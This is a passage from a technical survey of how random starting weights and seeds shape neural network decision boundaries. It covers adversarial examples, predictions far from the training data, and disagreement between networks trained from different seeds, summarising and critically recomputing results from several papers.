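Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on small problems. One training set had seven points on a diagonal line through the origin of the plane. The network had 100 hidden units with biases, and they trained all its layers from PyTorch's default starting weights. The boundary wiggled across the line and stayed close to it, so a short step sideways from a training point crossed the boundary. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding a penalty on squared weights, moved the boundary much further from the points in the sideways direction. A network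 with five layers behaved similarly. With 25 points on a plane in three dimensions, either remedy made the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane.

Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, dividing only the first layer's starting weights by various factors. They searched for the shortest shift from each of 200 points that changed the network's label. Smaller starting weights made these shifts longer when the search could leave the data subspace, but had almost no effect in a control where it had to stay inside. The same happened with points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. This is good evidence that shrinking the starting weights acts on the component left over from initialization and does not make the network more robust in general.

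For a different setting, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a bound on robustness in which the influence of the starting weights fades with more training passes. But in directions where the training data give the weights exactly zero gradient, that influence never fades without weight decay.

The random start can also harm robustness when no direction is frozen. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a simple model whose boundary begins in the most robust position because its biases start at zero. Any imbalance in the random starting weights makes gradient descent move the boundary away from that position, and the boundary returns extremely slowly.

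### The dimpled manifold model

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network mislabel it. Adversarial examples are easy to produce for ordinary image classifiers. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a network that labelled 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they changed each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range to mislead the network, accuracy fell to 3.7%. Leftover starting weights are only one of several proposed causes of adversarial examples.

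Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, observe that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They argue that during training the decision boundary first moves very close to the whole manifold, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. The boundary therefore runs just above or below every image, and a tiny step perpendicular to the manifold crosses it.

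Training might bring the boundary close to the manifold because misclassified images affect it most. If the untrained boundary passes well above a region that contains images of both classes, one class is already on its correct side and has little effect. The other is on the wrong side, so training moves the boundary down towards it. If the boundary starts below the images, training moves it up. According to Shamir and colleagues, the network also develops a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold, because shallow dimples in the boundary are then enough to separate neighbouring images of different classes.

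They checked this on real images by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured the shortest shift along the manifold that changes the label, and the shortest one away from it. The table gives these lengths as multiples of the shortest such shift in any direction. The last column shows the length expected along the manifold if the output's slope were spread evenly over all input dimensions.

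| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Shift away from manifold | Shift along manifold | Along manifold, if slope were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 1.03 | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.23 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.70 | 6.5 |

The shifts along the manifold are much longer, as the model predicts. But a slope equally steep in every direction would produce a similar difference, because most directions lead away from the manifold. Only on CIFAR-10 was the perpendicular slope steeper than such an even slope would imply. So these figures are weak evidence that training makes the slope especially steep perpendicular to the data.

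The dimpled manifold model differs from the theorems of Melamed and colleagues mainly in where that slope comes from. In the model, training creates the slope because it makes the data easier to fit, whereas in the theorems the slope comes from the starting weights and training cannot change it. The theorems do not cover some of the model's illustrations, because the data in those illustrations lie on a plane at height 0.5 in a cube. Every training input has a third coordinate of 0.5, so training can change the weights for that coordinate.

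Shamir and colleagues expect different networks to have boundaries that almost coincide with the image manifold but may differ greatly elsewhere. This suggests that networks trained from different seeds agree on natural images and disagree far from them. What happens just off the manifold is less clear. The untrained boundary has a random orientation, so one seed might put the "cat" side above the manifold and another might put it below. Both networks could label every training image correctly, but a downward step that changes the first network's label from "cat" to something else would make the second network more confident in "cat". Shamir and colleagues say the main open problem for their model is to explain why adversarial examples often work on networks with other starting weights. They hope the shared shape of the manifold will help explain this.

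### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function g that maps an input x to a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays at or above some non-negative level even when an adversary makes the worst small change to each input. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so a classifier will learn faint patterns that people do not notice and that a small change to the image can reverse.

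Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. They took the CIFAR-10 training images and changed each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then gave the image that class as its new label. To a person, almost every image in this new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images with their correct labels:

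| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. When the old class determines the new one, the visible content of the images consistently points to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the small changes. Leftover starting weights alone cannot explain this result. If the changes had pointed only in directions along which natural images do not vary, learning to recognise them would not have helped on natural images.

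On this account, the same adversarial examples should fool networks trained from different seeds. The fragile features are in the data, so any two networks trained on the data are likely to learn similar ones, and a change that reverses a feature should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

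Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment geometrically. The small changes move each image across the first network's boundary, so the changed images form a slightly warped manifold. The second network fits its boundary to this manifold using the new labels and ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary and suggest that the fragile features correspond to directions off the manifold.

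Whether that correspondence holds depends on how strictly "off the manifold" is defined. In the toy function f = x + c·z, where positive values mean label B, c keeps its random starting value if z is zero in every training example, so the effect of a shift in z depends on the seed. If z is instead 0.1 in every B example and −0.1 in every A example, training raises c for every seed, and lowering z then tends to turn B into A in all the networks. Seeds can therefore share a fragile feature along a direction only if the training data vary along it, though even slight variation can be enough if it helps predict the label.

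### Evidence for more than one cause

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran. Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10. They searched for small changes to images that fool one network but don't alter the predictions of copies trained from other seeds. They then trained new networks on the changed images, labelled with the new classes. Accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.3% when the new classes were random and 7.8% when they were determined by the old ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for unrestricted changes. Changes that fool a single seed therefore contain almost no information about the classes, which is also what one would expect if they came from leftover starting weights.

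These seed-specific changes were also easily undone. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training, the attacked network gave about 86% of the images their original labels again, whereas with ordinary adversarial changes it kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues also found that the smallest successful changes are often specific to one seed, while larger ones almost never are.

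Seed-specific changes should not all be attributed to frozen weights. New seeds can also change the data order, and the CIFAR-10 network was convolutional, so it had no weights that connected only to constant pixels. The experiment shows that both shared and seed-specific weaknesses exist, but not that the random starting weights cause the seed-specific ones.

Studies of the directions of adversarial changes also support a mixture of explanations. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) splits adversarial changes into the data's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The components with the most variation contribute very little, which supports accounts in which adversarial changes leave the data manifold. But individual components in the middle of the order contribute more than those at the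 end. If leftover weights were the main cause, contributions would not be expected to fall towards the end, where the training signal is weakest.

Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites this work and concludes that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues cite it for the view that the on-manifold examples are ordinary generalisation errors. If so, these examples can still differ between seeds, but for the same reasons as other mistakes on test images.

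### Curved data

The theorems of Melamed and colleagues assume that the data lie in a flat subspace, and the proof does not carry over to a curved manifold. Suppose the data lie on a circle around the origin of the plane. The horizontal direction is perpendicular to the circle at (1, 0) but runs along it at (0, 1), so the data vary in that direction and training changes the first-layer weights for the horizontal coordinate. The same holds for every other direction in the plane, so none is frozen. In general, the only frozen directions are those perpendicular to the smallest linear subspace that contains the manifold, and that subspace may be the whole input space.

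Adversarial changes can still point away from a curved manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on points from circles and measured the angle between adversarial changes and the directions perpendicular to the data. With one perpendicular direction, 88% of the changes were within 10 degrees of it, compared with 11% for random directions in a plane. Nearly all were within 20 degrees, whether there were 1, 10, 100 or 500 perpendicular directions. These results are averages over 20 training runs, so they show that networks from different runs tend to be vulnerable perpendicular to the data, but not whether they share the same perpendicular direction when there are hundreds.

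Melamed and colleagues pose as an open problem which manifolds, data distributions and networks guarantee, in general, that some small shift perpendicular to the data changes the predicted label. An answer for curved data would also have to cover how the random starting weights affect the direction of that shift when training changes all the weights involved.

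## Predictions on inputs far from all training data

Just outside the training data, what remains of the starting weights after training affects where the nearest decision boundary lies. Much further away, Katzir and Elovici's claim suggests that there are many small regions with arbitrary labels, arranged differently for every seed. Three lines of work count against this, but they do not settle whether two seeds agree, partly because "far from the data" means something different in each.

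### Images made of random pixels

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, prove that a network whose output varies smoothly gives nearly the same output on most images made of random pixels. Let f(x) be the probability that the network assigns to one class, for an image x with n pixel values between 0 and 1. The smoothness condition is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · |x − y|

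for any two images x and y. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 can then change the output by at most 0.01 · L. If m is the median output over all possible images, a uniformly random image has an output within t of m with probability at least

1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The proof uses the fact that in a high-dimensional cube, almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half of the cube. Images with an output of m or less fill at least half of the cube of possible images, so a short step from almost any image reaches one of them. Since the output varies smoothly, the original image's output cannot be much above m. The same argument applied to images with an output of m or more shows that the output is rarely much below m.

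For CIFAR-10 images (n = 3,072), L = 10 and t = 0.1 give a probability of at least about 0.92. The short step in the proof is then 0.55 long, whereas two random images are typically about 23 apart. However, the exponent in the published formula seems to be twice as large as it should be. Both the inequality that the proof starts from and the proof's last line give πnt²/L², which lowers the guaranteed probability to about 0.78. For ImageNet-sized images, the probability is practically 1 with either exponent.

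A more serious problem is that ordinary classifiers are steeper than L = 10. In the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, changing each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range made a network mislabel most CIFAR-10 images. If such a change lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to below 50%, L must be at least 34. For 3,072 pixel values, the formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The steep places may lie mostly near photographs, but the proof works only if the limit holds everywhere.

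Trained networks nevertheless behave much as the lemma suggests. Somepalli and colleagues plotted the predicted labels on planes through three random images and found large regions that each had a single label. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* shows that DenseNet labelled all such images "bird", while a vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile".

This constancy holds within one network and does not show that networks with different seeds share the same constant prediction. One seed could label almost all noise "bird" and another "frog". Both would satisfy the lemma, yet their churn on noise would be close to 100%, higher than if their labels were random. Something similar happens before training, when many networks assign nearly all photographs to one class. It is unknown whether a trained network's most common label for noise comes from its initial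 function.

A network that gives typical noise images the same label can still have regions of other classes nearby. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, started from noise images and searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value that made a network as confident as possible. With ordinary training on any of four datasets, average confidence reached 100%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a similar search that starts from random noise and follows the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gives a chosen class more than 90% probability. The resulting images for each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Part of that number probably reflects the random starting images, which already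 vary in every dimension. Still, the search succeeded for every class, so the boundary around noise is more complicated than random sampling shows.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, find that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often approach one particular constant. It is the best prediction that a network could make without looking at the input,

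c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ loss(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels. With cross-entropy, c* is the share of each class in the training set. If 60% of the labels are A and 40% are B, the network should move towards 60% for A and 40% for B. With the squared loss, c* is the average target. It depends only on the labels and the loss, so it is the same for every seed.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with residual and other convolutional networks for images and a small transformer for text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The score was the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer,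 from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. As the score rose, the average distance between the networks' predictions and c* fell for all three loss functions they tried.

The review data are weaker evidence than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews, which would probably have had less confident predictions anyway. Some of the networks predicted a number together with its standard deviation, and the predicted standard deviation grew as inputs became less familiar. This matches the constant guess but does not fit another possible explanation, that the outputs simply shrink towards zero, which for cross-entropy means equal probabilities.

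In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a trained layer responds strongly to the few directions that its usual inputs occupy, and the features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions. The signal therefore weakens as it passes through the later layers, until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this weakening directly on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to c*.

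They support this with theorems about deep ReLU networks trained indefinitely with tiny steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each weight matrix passes on nearly only one direction, so an input produces a small output if its features have almost no component along that direction in even one layer. If the last layer has a bias, that bias becomes proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the boundary. This gives roughly the constant guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

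Whatever remains of the starting weights after training could weaken the drift, since it also responds to directions that the training data do not occupy. But Kang and colleagues saw the drift even on three datasets where they used no weight decay, so it does not seem to require training that erases the starting weights. What remains of those weights may still contribute to the small signal that is added to the biases.

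Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. Adversarial changes to MNIST digits made the signal stronger and moved predictions away from it, although the changed digits were less like the training data. In networks that predict age from faces, blur moved predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, moved them away. The networks predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks treated rough texture as wrinkles.

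The drift is also often incomplete. Hein and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on test images and 82.5% on smoothed noise, whereas the constant guess would be 10%. For MNIST, the figures were 99.1% and 46.3%. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks separate classes much less clearly on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

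Two networks whose outputs are close to the same constant can still assign different labels. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so the constant guess gives every class a probability of 10%. Both networks could output probabilities close to that, with one putting "bird" slightly ahead and the other "frog". As in the one-point example, even a tiny contribution from the seed can then determine the label. If 60% of the training labels were A, the same small differences would not matter, and both networks would choose A.

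The choice of loss can remove the tie. Kang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the constant guess favours abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became noisier. For such a network, the data and the loss largely determine the answer on unfamiliar inputs, even though the training data contain no such inputs.

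### Straight lines away from the origin

Multiplying an input by a growing factor α has a different effect. A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and in each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues use this to show what happens along the ray αx. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score of class k is

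f_k(αx) = α · (v_k·x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k·x wins in the end. Its lead over the others grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 100%, except in the unlikely case that two classes have exactly the same slope.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and B's score minus A's is 0.5α − 3. The network predicts A for α below 6 and B for α above 6. At α = 20 the difference is 7, and the network gives B a probability of 99.9%.

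The vectors v_k are the rows of the matrix

V = W_out D_H W_H … D₁ W₁,

where W₁ to W_H hold the weights of the H hidden layers and W_out those of the output layer. Each D is a table that keeps the active units of a layer and sets the others to zero. The biases appear only in a_k. They can also affect which units are active, but this effect disappears far out, because multiplying the input by α is equivalent to keeping the input, dividing every bias by α and multiplying the output by α. For large α, the network therefore gives αx the same label that it would give x if all its biases were zero. The biases that dominate in the explanation by Kang and colleagues have no say in the end.

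The label eventually stops changing along each ray, so beyond some distance the boundary cannot enclose isolated regions. Instead, it approaches a set of cones that start at the origin.

Whether the random start determines which class gets which cone depends on the direction of the ray. Under plain gradient descent, the first-layer sums along a ray orthogonal to the data subspace contain only biases and starting weights that training left unchanged. The biases soon become negligible with distance, so two seeds can easily end up with different winning classes there. Along a ray inside the data subspace, training has changed the first-layer weights involved, so seeds are more likely to agree on the winning class. On a mixed ray, both contributions grow at the same rate, so the random contribution does not become more important further out. In the toy function f = x + c·z, for example, the point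 (1, 5) has the same label as (100, 500) for any given c.

Hein and colleagues' theorem does not specify how far from the origin this straight-line behaviour begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show how quickly it emerges in wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with the squared loss in the lazy regime. At distance t from the origin, the slope along a ray differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t. This is because a bias acts like an extra input fixed at 1, so as the real input gets longer, the share of units that the bias can switch on or off falls in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, they also fitted straight lines to the outputs just outside the training range, and these lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

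A formula for the trained network that leaves out the initial function gives the same slope along a given ray for every seed. Including the initial function adds a slope that differs between seeds, because a ReLU network's initial function also becomes linear along each ray. Both this slope and the one determined by the data persist at any distance, so the chance that two seeds give different labels levels off at a value that depends on the ray's direction.

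Training data can even determine the network's output at any distance from the training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that if the true function is linear and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, the trained network approaches the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, the error outside the training range was small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when one coordinate was constant in the training data or some coordinates were restricted to one sign.

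These results apply to ReLU and similar units, but not to units such as tanh, whose output flattens out for large inputs instead of growing linearly. They also do not apply to networks with the kind of normalisation layers used in language models, because scaling up the input then has little effect on the output. Image inputs are also limited because pixel values cannot exceed 1. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they cut the enlarged values back to the allowed range, the networks still classified over 98% of the images with confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, however, this sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, which makes the image almost white, unlike the noise that the lemma of Somepalli and colleagues describes.

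Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give all classes equal probabilities on noise images and on the most misleading images near each one. Average confidence on noise fell to about 10% for CIFAR-10, while the test error hardly changed. Multiplying random images by a large enough factor still raised the confidence to 99.9%, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. This training constrains the predicted label less than it seems to, because equal probabilities again leave the classes tied.

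### Unfamiliar inputs and long inputs

Kang and colleagues' finding that networks predict cautiously far from the data is compatible with Hein and colleagues' finding that confidence grows there, because an input can be far from the data either in its direction or in its length. Once a ray stays in one linear region, the difference between two class scores is a + αs, where α scales the input's length, a comes from the biases and s comes from the weights. An unfamiliar direction tends to make s small, so a mostly determines the difference at ordinary lengths. Lengthening the input increases α until αs outweighs a.

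Take a training set in which A is the more common label, and suppose the biases favour A by 2. On some unfamiliar image, leftover starting weights give one seed s = −0.1 and another s = 0.1:

| Scaling factor α | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 87% | A, 89% |
| 50 | B, 95% | A, 99.9% |

The two networks agree at the image's ordinary length (α = 1), although their slopes have opposite signs. The networks disagree once α exceeds 20. If the classes were equally common and a were zero, they would disagree at every length, but with almost no confidence at α = 1.

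The noise images in the lemma have ordinary lengths and are distinctive because they are typical of the whole cube of possible images. Together, the three results suggest that the decision boundary far from the training data has a fairly simple layout, with large regions rather than many small ones. The architecture and the training labels determine much of that layout. The random starting weights could still determine which label a very large region gets, so a simple boundary is not necessarily predictable.

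### Comparisons between seeds

A direct test of how starting weights affect predictions far from the data would train networks that differ only in those weights, then compare their labels on noise, enlarged inputs and other distant inputs. A search for such tests published in 2025 or 2026 found none. In their work on white noise, Belrose and Scherlis measured changes in one network's probabilities. Somepalli and colleagues compared seeds numerically on planes through real photographs. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found consistent boundary curvature across seeds, but they measured it around correctly classified test images. Two boundaries can also have the same average curvature and lie in different places.

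In the closest recent experiment, reported in *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained three groups of 20 convolutional networks, each from its own random start. One group learned CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, another learned the same photographs with random labels, and the third learned images of random pixels with labels unrelated to them. The networks trained with correct labels made similar predictions on new images. As training went on, those trained with random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed more and more confidently on new ones. Attri and Guth report that the label these networks predicted for a new photograph was spread evenly across the ten classes from one random start to another. Two such networks would therefore disagree on about 90% of new photographs.

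This experiment does not test the effect of distance, because the new images came from the same source as the training images. It shows that predictions on inputs close to the training data can depend on the seed as much as predictions on any far-away input could, if the training labels contain no pattern that extends to those inputs. The networks trained on random pixels also disagreed strongly on new random-pixel images. They had learned to give confident and different labels to thousands of noise images, so their outputs presumably change too steeply for the lemma's guarantee to apply. The uniform labels that Somepalli and colleagues found on noise therefore depend on training with photographs, and networks trained on other data do not always produce them.

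## How much boundaries differ from seed to seed, and why

Several studies have compared networks from different seeds on inputs close to ordinary images. Their results differ but are compatible, because they tested different inputs. In one test, small changes that made one network mislabel a handwritten digit caused errors in only 8% of networks with other starting weights. In another, two networks of the same design gave the same label to 84% of points on planes drawn through three photographs. Neither test shows whether the differences are caused by what remains of the starting weights after training.

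### Altered images tried on other networks

Katzir and Elovici trained a convolutional network on MNIST. For each of 1,000 test digits, they found 100 small changes that each altered the network's label. The changed images lay just across the network's decision boundary. They then gave all 100,000 images to 100 target networks with the same architecture, training data and algorithm but different starting weights. On average, a change altered the label in 8% of the target networks, and only 2% of the target networks gave the image the same wrong label as the first network. They repeated the test with 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and 101 copies of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and the averages were 36% and 23%.

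Whether a change to an image also fooled other networks depended heavily on the original image. For MNIST, the fooling rates of the 100 changes to a single image typically had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all the changed images. Some digits are probably ambiguous enough to lie near every network's boundary.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can predict whether a particular changed image will fool a particular network without knowing that network's weights. They do not report how often two target networks responded differently to the same image, but one can estimate this from their figures. If a changed image fools a share p of the targets, two randomly chosen targets respond differently with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all images, this is

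2(m − m² − s²),

where m is the mean of p and s its standard deviation. For MNIST, m = 0.08 and s = 0.18 give about 8%. So two target networks usually responded alike, mostly because both kept their original label. The source network was the exception, as one would expect when the search selects images that cross its boundary.

For CIFAR-10, s = 0.45 gives only 6%, but this figure may be unreliable. With a mean of 0.36, s cannot exceed 0.48, so s = 0.45 would mean that most changes fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. That is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's description of changes that fool every target as extremely rare.

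They also tested how much the result depends on the source network. They ran identical searches on two VGG-19 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and compared how each matched pair of changes did on the 100 targets. The outcomes agreed in 80% of cases, but many of those were pairs that fooled no target. Without those pairs, agreement fell to 27%.

These percentages imply that about 73% of the pairs fooled no target, since 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 is about 0.80. The average fooling rate was then at most 27%, but the previous experiment with the same recipe gave 36%. Either the rate varies considerably between source networks or the two experiments counted outcomes differently. The 27% also does not measure how differently two networks label the same input, because each search followed its own network's boundary and so the two changes in a pair produced different images.

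In their last experiment, Katzir and Elovici replaced the MNIST target networks with 100 random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The changed digits altered the label in 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the networks. The forests' boundaries probably didn't resemble the source network's more closely than those of networks with the same architecture, so the fooling rate evidently depends on how fragile the target is as well as how similar it is to the source.

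### Planes through three photographs

Somepalli and colleagues compared labels over whole areas. They picked three random CIFAR-10 training images, took the plane that passes through all three, and recorded each network's label at 2,500 points on and around the triangle between them. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two networks give the same label, averaged over 500 such planes. They trained each architecture five times. The table shows the scores for two optimisers, along with test accuracy for the first of them:

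| Network | Same label, gradient descent | Same label, Adam | Test accuracy, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 79.8% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 81.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 69.6% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 67.8% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, but they disagreed on 16.3% of the points on these planes. Their boundaries therefore differ more in the regions between images than their disagreement on test images would suggest. Accuracy does not fully explain the reproducibility scores, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer but less reproducible.

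The network's design affected the boundaries more, and more systematically, than the seed did. The convolutional networks all had similar boundaries, with or without skip connections. On one plane, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Boundaries were most reproducible in the widest network, a residual network with 30 times the usual number of channels.

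An experiment with distillation, in which a student network learns to match a trained teacher's outputs, suggests that training targets affect the boundary even when the starting weights are the same. Somepalli and colleagues trained students from the same starting weights with and without a teacher. In almost every combination of student and teacher, the student that learned from the teacher had boundaries closer to the teacher's.

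Decision boundaries varied most from seed to seed in networks barely large enough to fit their training data. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at many widths, with 20% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. With about 10 filters in its first layers, compared with the standard 64, the network could just fit nearly all the labels, and its decision regions broke into many small fragments that differed between seeds. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions and similar boundaries across seeds. With clean labels, agreement between seeds also dipped, but by less.

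The small, oddly placed regions that wrong labels force on a network can't account for the fragments, because the wider networks fitted the wrong labels too and had fewer fragments. The instability also isn't specific to the random start, since Somepalli and colleagues found a similar curve when they kept the starting weights fixed and varied the sample of training data.

### How both results can hold

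On a straight line of length 1 from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog, one network's boundary might cross at 0.50 and another's at 0.53. The networks agree on 97% of the line, so their boundaries are almost identical by the measure of Somepalli and colleagues. But changing the cat photograph to the image at 0.51 fools only the first network, so the change fails by Katzir and Elovici's measure.

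If the second network's boundary were equally likely to lie on either side of the first's, such a change would still work about half the time. Success is rarer than that because the search targets directions in which the first network's boundary is unusually close, and the second network's boundary will usually be further away in those directions.

Random points on a plane through photographs also rarely test the directions in which a network is most fragile, which differ between networks. A shift along frozen directions that flips one network's label would barely change another's output.

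The 36% fooling rate for VGG-19 is evidence against Katzir and Elovici's own claim that the starting weights alone determine the boundary where data are sparse, because changes found on one network would rarely fool another if their nearby boundaries came from unrelated random draws. The networks must share something learned from the data, such as the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The 8% rate for MNIST means the starting weights could have had a larger effect there, but those networks were convolutional, so they had no separate weights for the always-zero pixels.

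Paiton and colleagues measured how far the boundary lies from a test image in a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of the closest boundary they could find. They trained MNIST networks from five seeds, with and without adversarial examples in the training data. The distances varied less between seeds for a given image than between images for a given seed. They used only one seed per model on CIFAR-10 because the MNIST results varied so little. Adding adversarial examples to the CIFAR-10 training data changed the distances far more than switching architecture did.

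The distance from an image to the boundary thus seems to depend mainly on the image and the training method, but the direction in which the boundary is closest may still depend on the seed. Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions with a nearby boundary for every CIFAR-10 image they tested. Even that many directions would barely overlap between two networks by chance, because in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a direction from one random 50-dimensional subspace has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in another.

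### Surviving values and amplified differences

A seed can change the final boundary because a starting value survives training, as c does in the toy function f = x + c·z. It can also do so because training amplifies a tiny difference between two starts, even if nothing recognisable remains of either. An artificial model with a single weight θ shows how this works:

f(x, z) = (θ − 0.3)² · x + θ · z.

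Suppose the only training example is x = 1, z = 0, with target 1. Both θ = 1.3 and θ = −0.7 fit it exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error pushes θ up to 1.3 if it starts a little above 0.3 and down to −0.7 if it starts a little below. The output at the unconstrained point x = 0, z = 1 is θ itself:

| Starting value of θ | Output at (0, 1) before training | Output at (0, 1) after training |
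|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.7 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

The starting values 0.29 and 0.31 give the same label before training and opposite labels afterwards. The starting values 0.31 and 1.00 are much further apart, but training erases the difference between them. In all three runs the training signal moves θ away from its starting value, so a weak signal cannot explain why the label at (0, 1) depends on the starting value.

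Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small a change to the starting weights can still matter. They trained a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 twice, with the same data order, image augmentation and arithmetic, but changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After one pass through the data, the networks' accuracies were 25.7% and 25.6%. After three passes they were 41.3% and 30.9%. At the end of training both were close to 90%.

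Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks with such one-bit changes and compared their churn with that of 100 networks with entirely new starting weights. They did the same for other networks:

| Network and dataset | Churn, one bit changed | Churn, new starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.2% |
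| 14-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.54% |

For the 14-layer image network, keeping the starting weights and changing only the data order gave 10.6% disagreement. Keeping both and leaving only the tiny rounding differences of a fast GPU library gave 10.5%, and changing everything together gave 10.7%. If these sources contributed separately, their combined effect should have been clearly larger than any one of them. Each disturbance seems to grow until the networks are about as different as the training recipe lets them become. A small language model showed the same pattern, with the most likely next word differing in 17.7% of cases after one-bit changes and 17.3% with new starting weights.

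Churn depends strongly on width. Making the 14-layer network four times as wide cut churn from 10.7% to 5.0%, and making it eight times as wide cut it to 3.8%. Churn therefore fell roughly in proportion to 1/√width, as the 1/width law for output variance would suggest. Summers and Dinneen caution that wider networks were also more accurate, which reduces churn whatever the cause. One-bit changes gave nearly the same churn as all sources together at almost every width, so width does not seem to reduce churn by making leftover starting weights less important.

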